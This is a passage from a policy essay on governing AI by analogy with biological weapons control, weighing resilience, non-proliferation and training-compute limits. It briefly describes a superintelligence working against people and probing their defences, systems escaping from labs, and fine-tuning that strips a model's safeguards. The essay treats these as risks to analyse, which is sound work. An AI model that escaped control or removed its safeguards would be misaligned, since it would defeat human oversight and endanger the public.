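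The United States tried a version of this after it rejected the BWC protocol. Whitehair and Brugger report that Mahley suggested improving the response to outbreaks, partly because countries that can contain a disease are less attractive targets. Vaccines and disease monitoring help against both natural and deliberate epidemics, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes. But defensive research can also be dual use. In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory.

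Resilience is a strong answer to the spread of AI that is about as capable as today's, especially if open-weight models will soon match the models that leading companies restrict. It is a much weaker answer to loss of control. A society becomes resilient by surviving failures and learning from them, but people might not get a second attempt against a superintelligence that worked against them, and it could look for weaknesses in their defences. Open access to such a system would do little to help if defenders could not control it either.

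Narayanan and Kapoor address this worry, but they doubt that AI will gain that kind of power suddenly, because companies and governments adopt new technology slowly and can decide how much authority to give it. They also think many defences against human attackers would work against a badly behaved AI. They and MIRI's researchers could agree about defences such as spam filters and vaccines and still disagree about almost everything else, because they differ on whether there will be time to correct mistakes. If there is time, resilience offers most of the benefits of non-proliferation and is easier to achieve; otherwise, somebody has to stop the dangerous system from being built.

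### Does a limit on scale avoid the problem?

A limit on the computation used in a training run seems to avoid the dual-use problem, because inspectors don't have to ask what the model is for. The 1946 plan for atomic energy had the same advantage. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer such a limit to tests for dangerous abilities. Tests can find only the dangers that somebody thought to look for, whereas a government can limit computation before the model exists.

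This removes the need to tell military from civilian uses, which made biology so hard to inspect. The distinction never mattered much to people who fear superintelligence, because a system that escaped from a drug company could be as dangerous as one that escaped from an army. Inspectors would still have to tell a large training run from other heavy computing, but that is a narrower task than judging intentions.

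The rule does not address integration. Inspectors would have to examine data centres that also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, so governments would still worry about what else the inspectors might learn. The rule would also stop harmless projects along with dangerous ones, which is why Hickey calls control of computing a "coarse tool". The BWC lets biologists keep studying anthrax, but a limit on training would deny everybody the medical and scientific benefits of a larger model, which are a large part of why governments want one.

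A limit on training also does little about models that already exist. The fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards takes far less computing than any threshold in use or under discussion. Gomes calls this a blind spot in the EU's rules, which treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the change is significant. Because training methods improve, Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower the limit whenever a model reached a given standard with less computing than before. The experts would then have to measure what models can do, though they still wouldn't have to determine how people used them.

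President Biden's 2023 order on AI shows how easily a rule based on computing power can come to depend on a model's use. It required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because even a fairly small one might help somebody design a pathogen. To apply the lower threshold, officials had to know what data a model was trained on. A general model that learned biology from textbooks and scientific papers fell under the higher one. A limit on scale is therefore better suited to preventing the first superintelligence, if building one takes an enormous training run, than to stopping someone with a modest model and a laboratory from making biological weapons.
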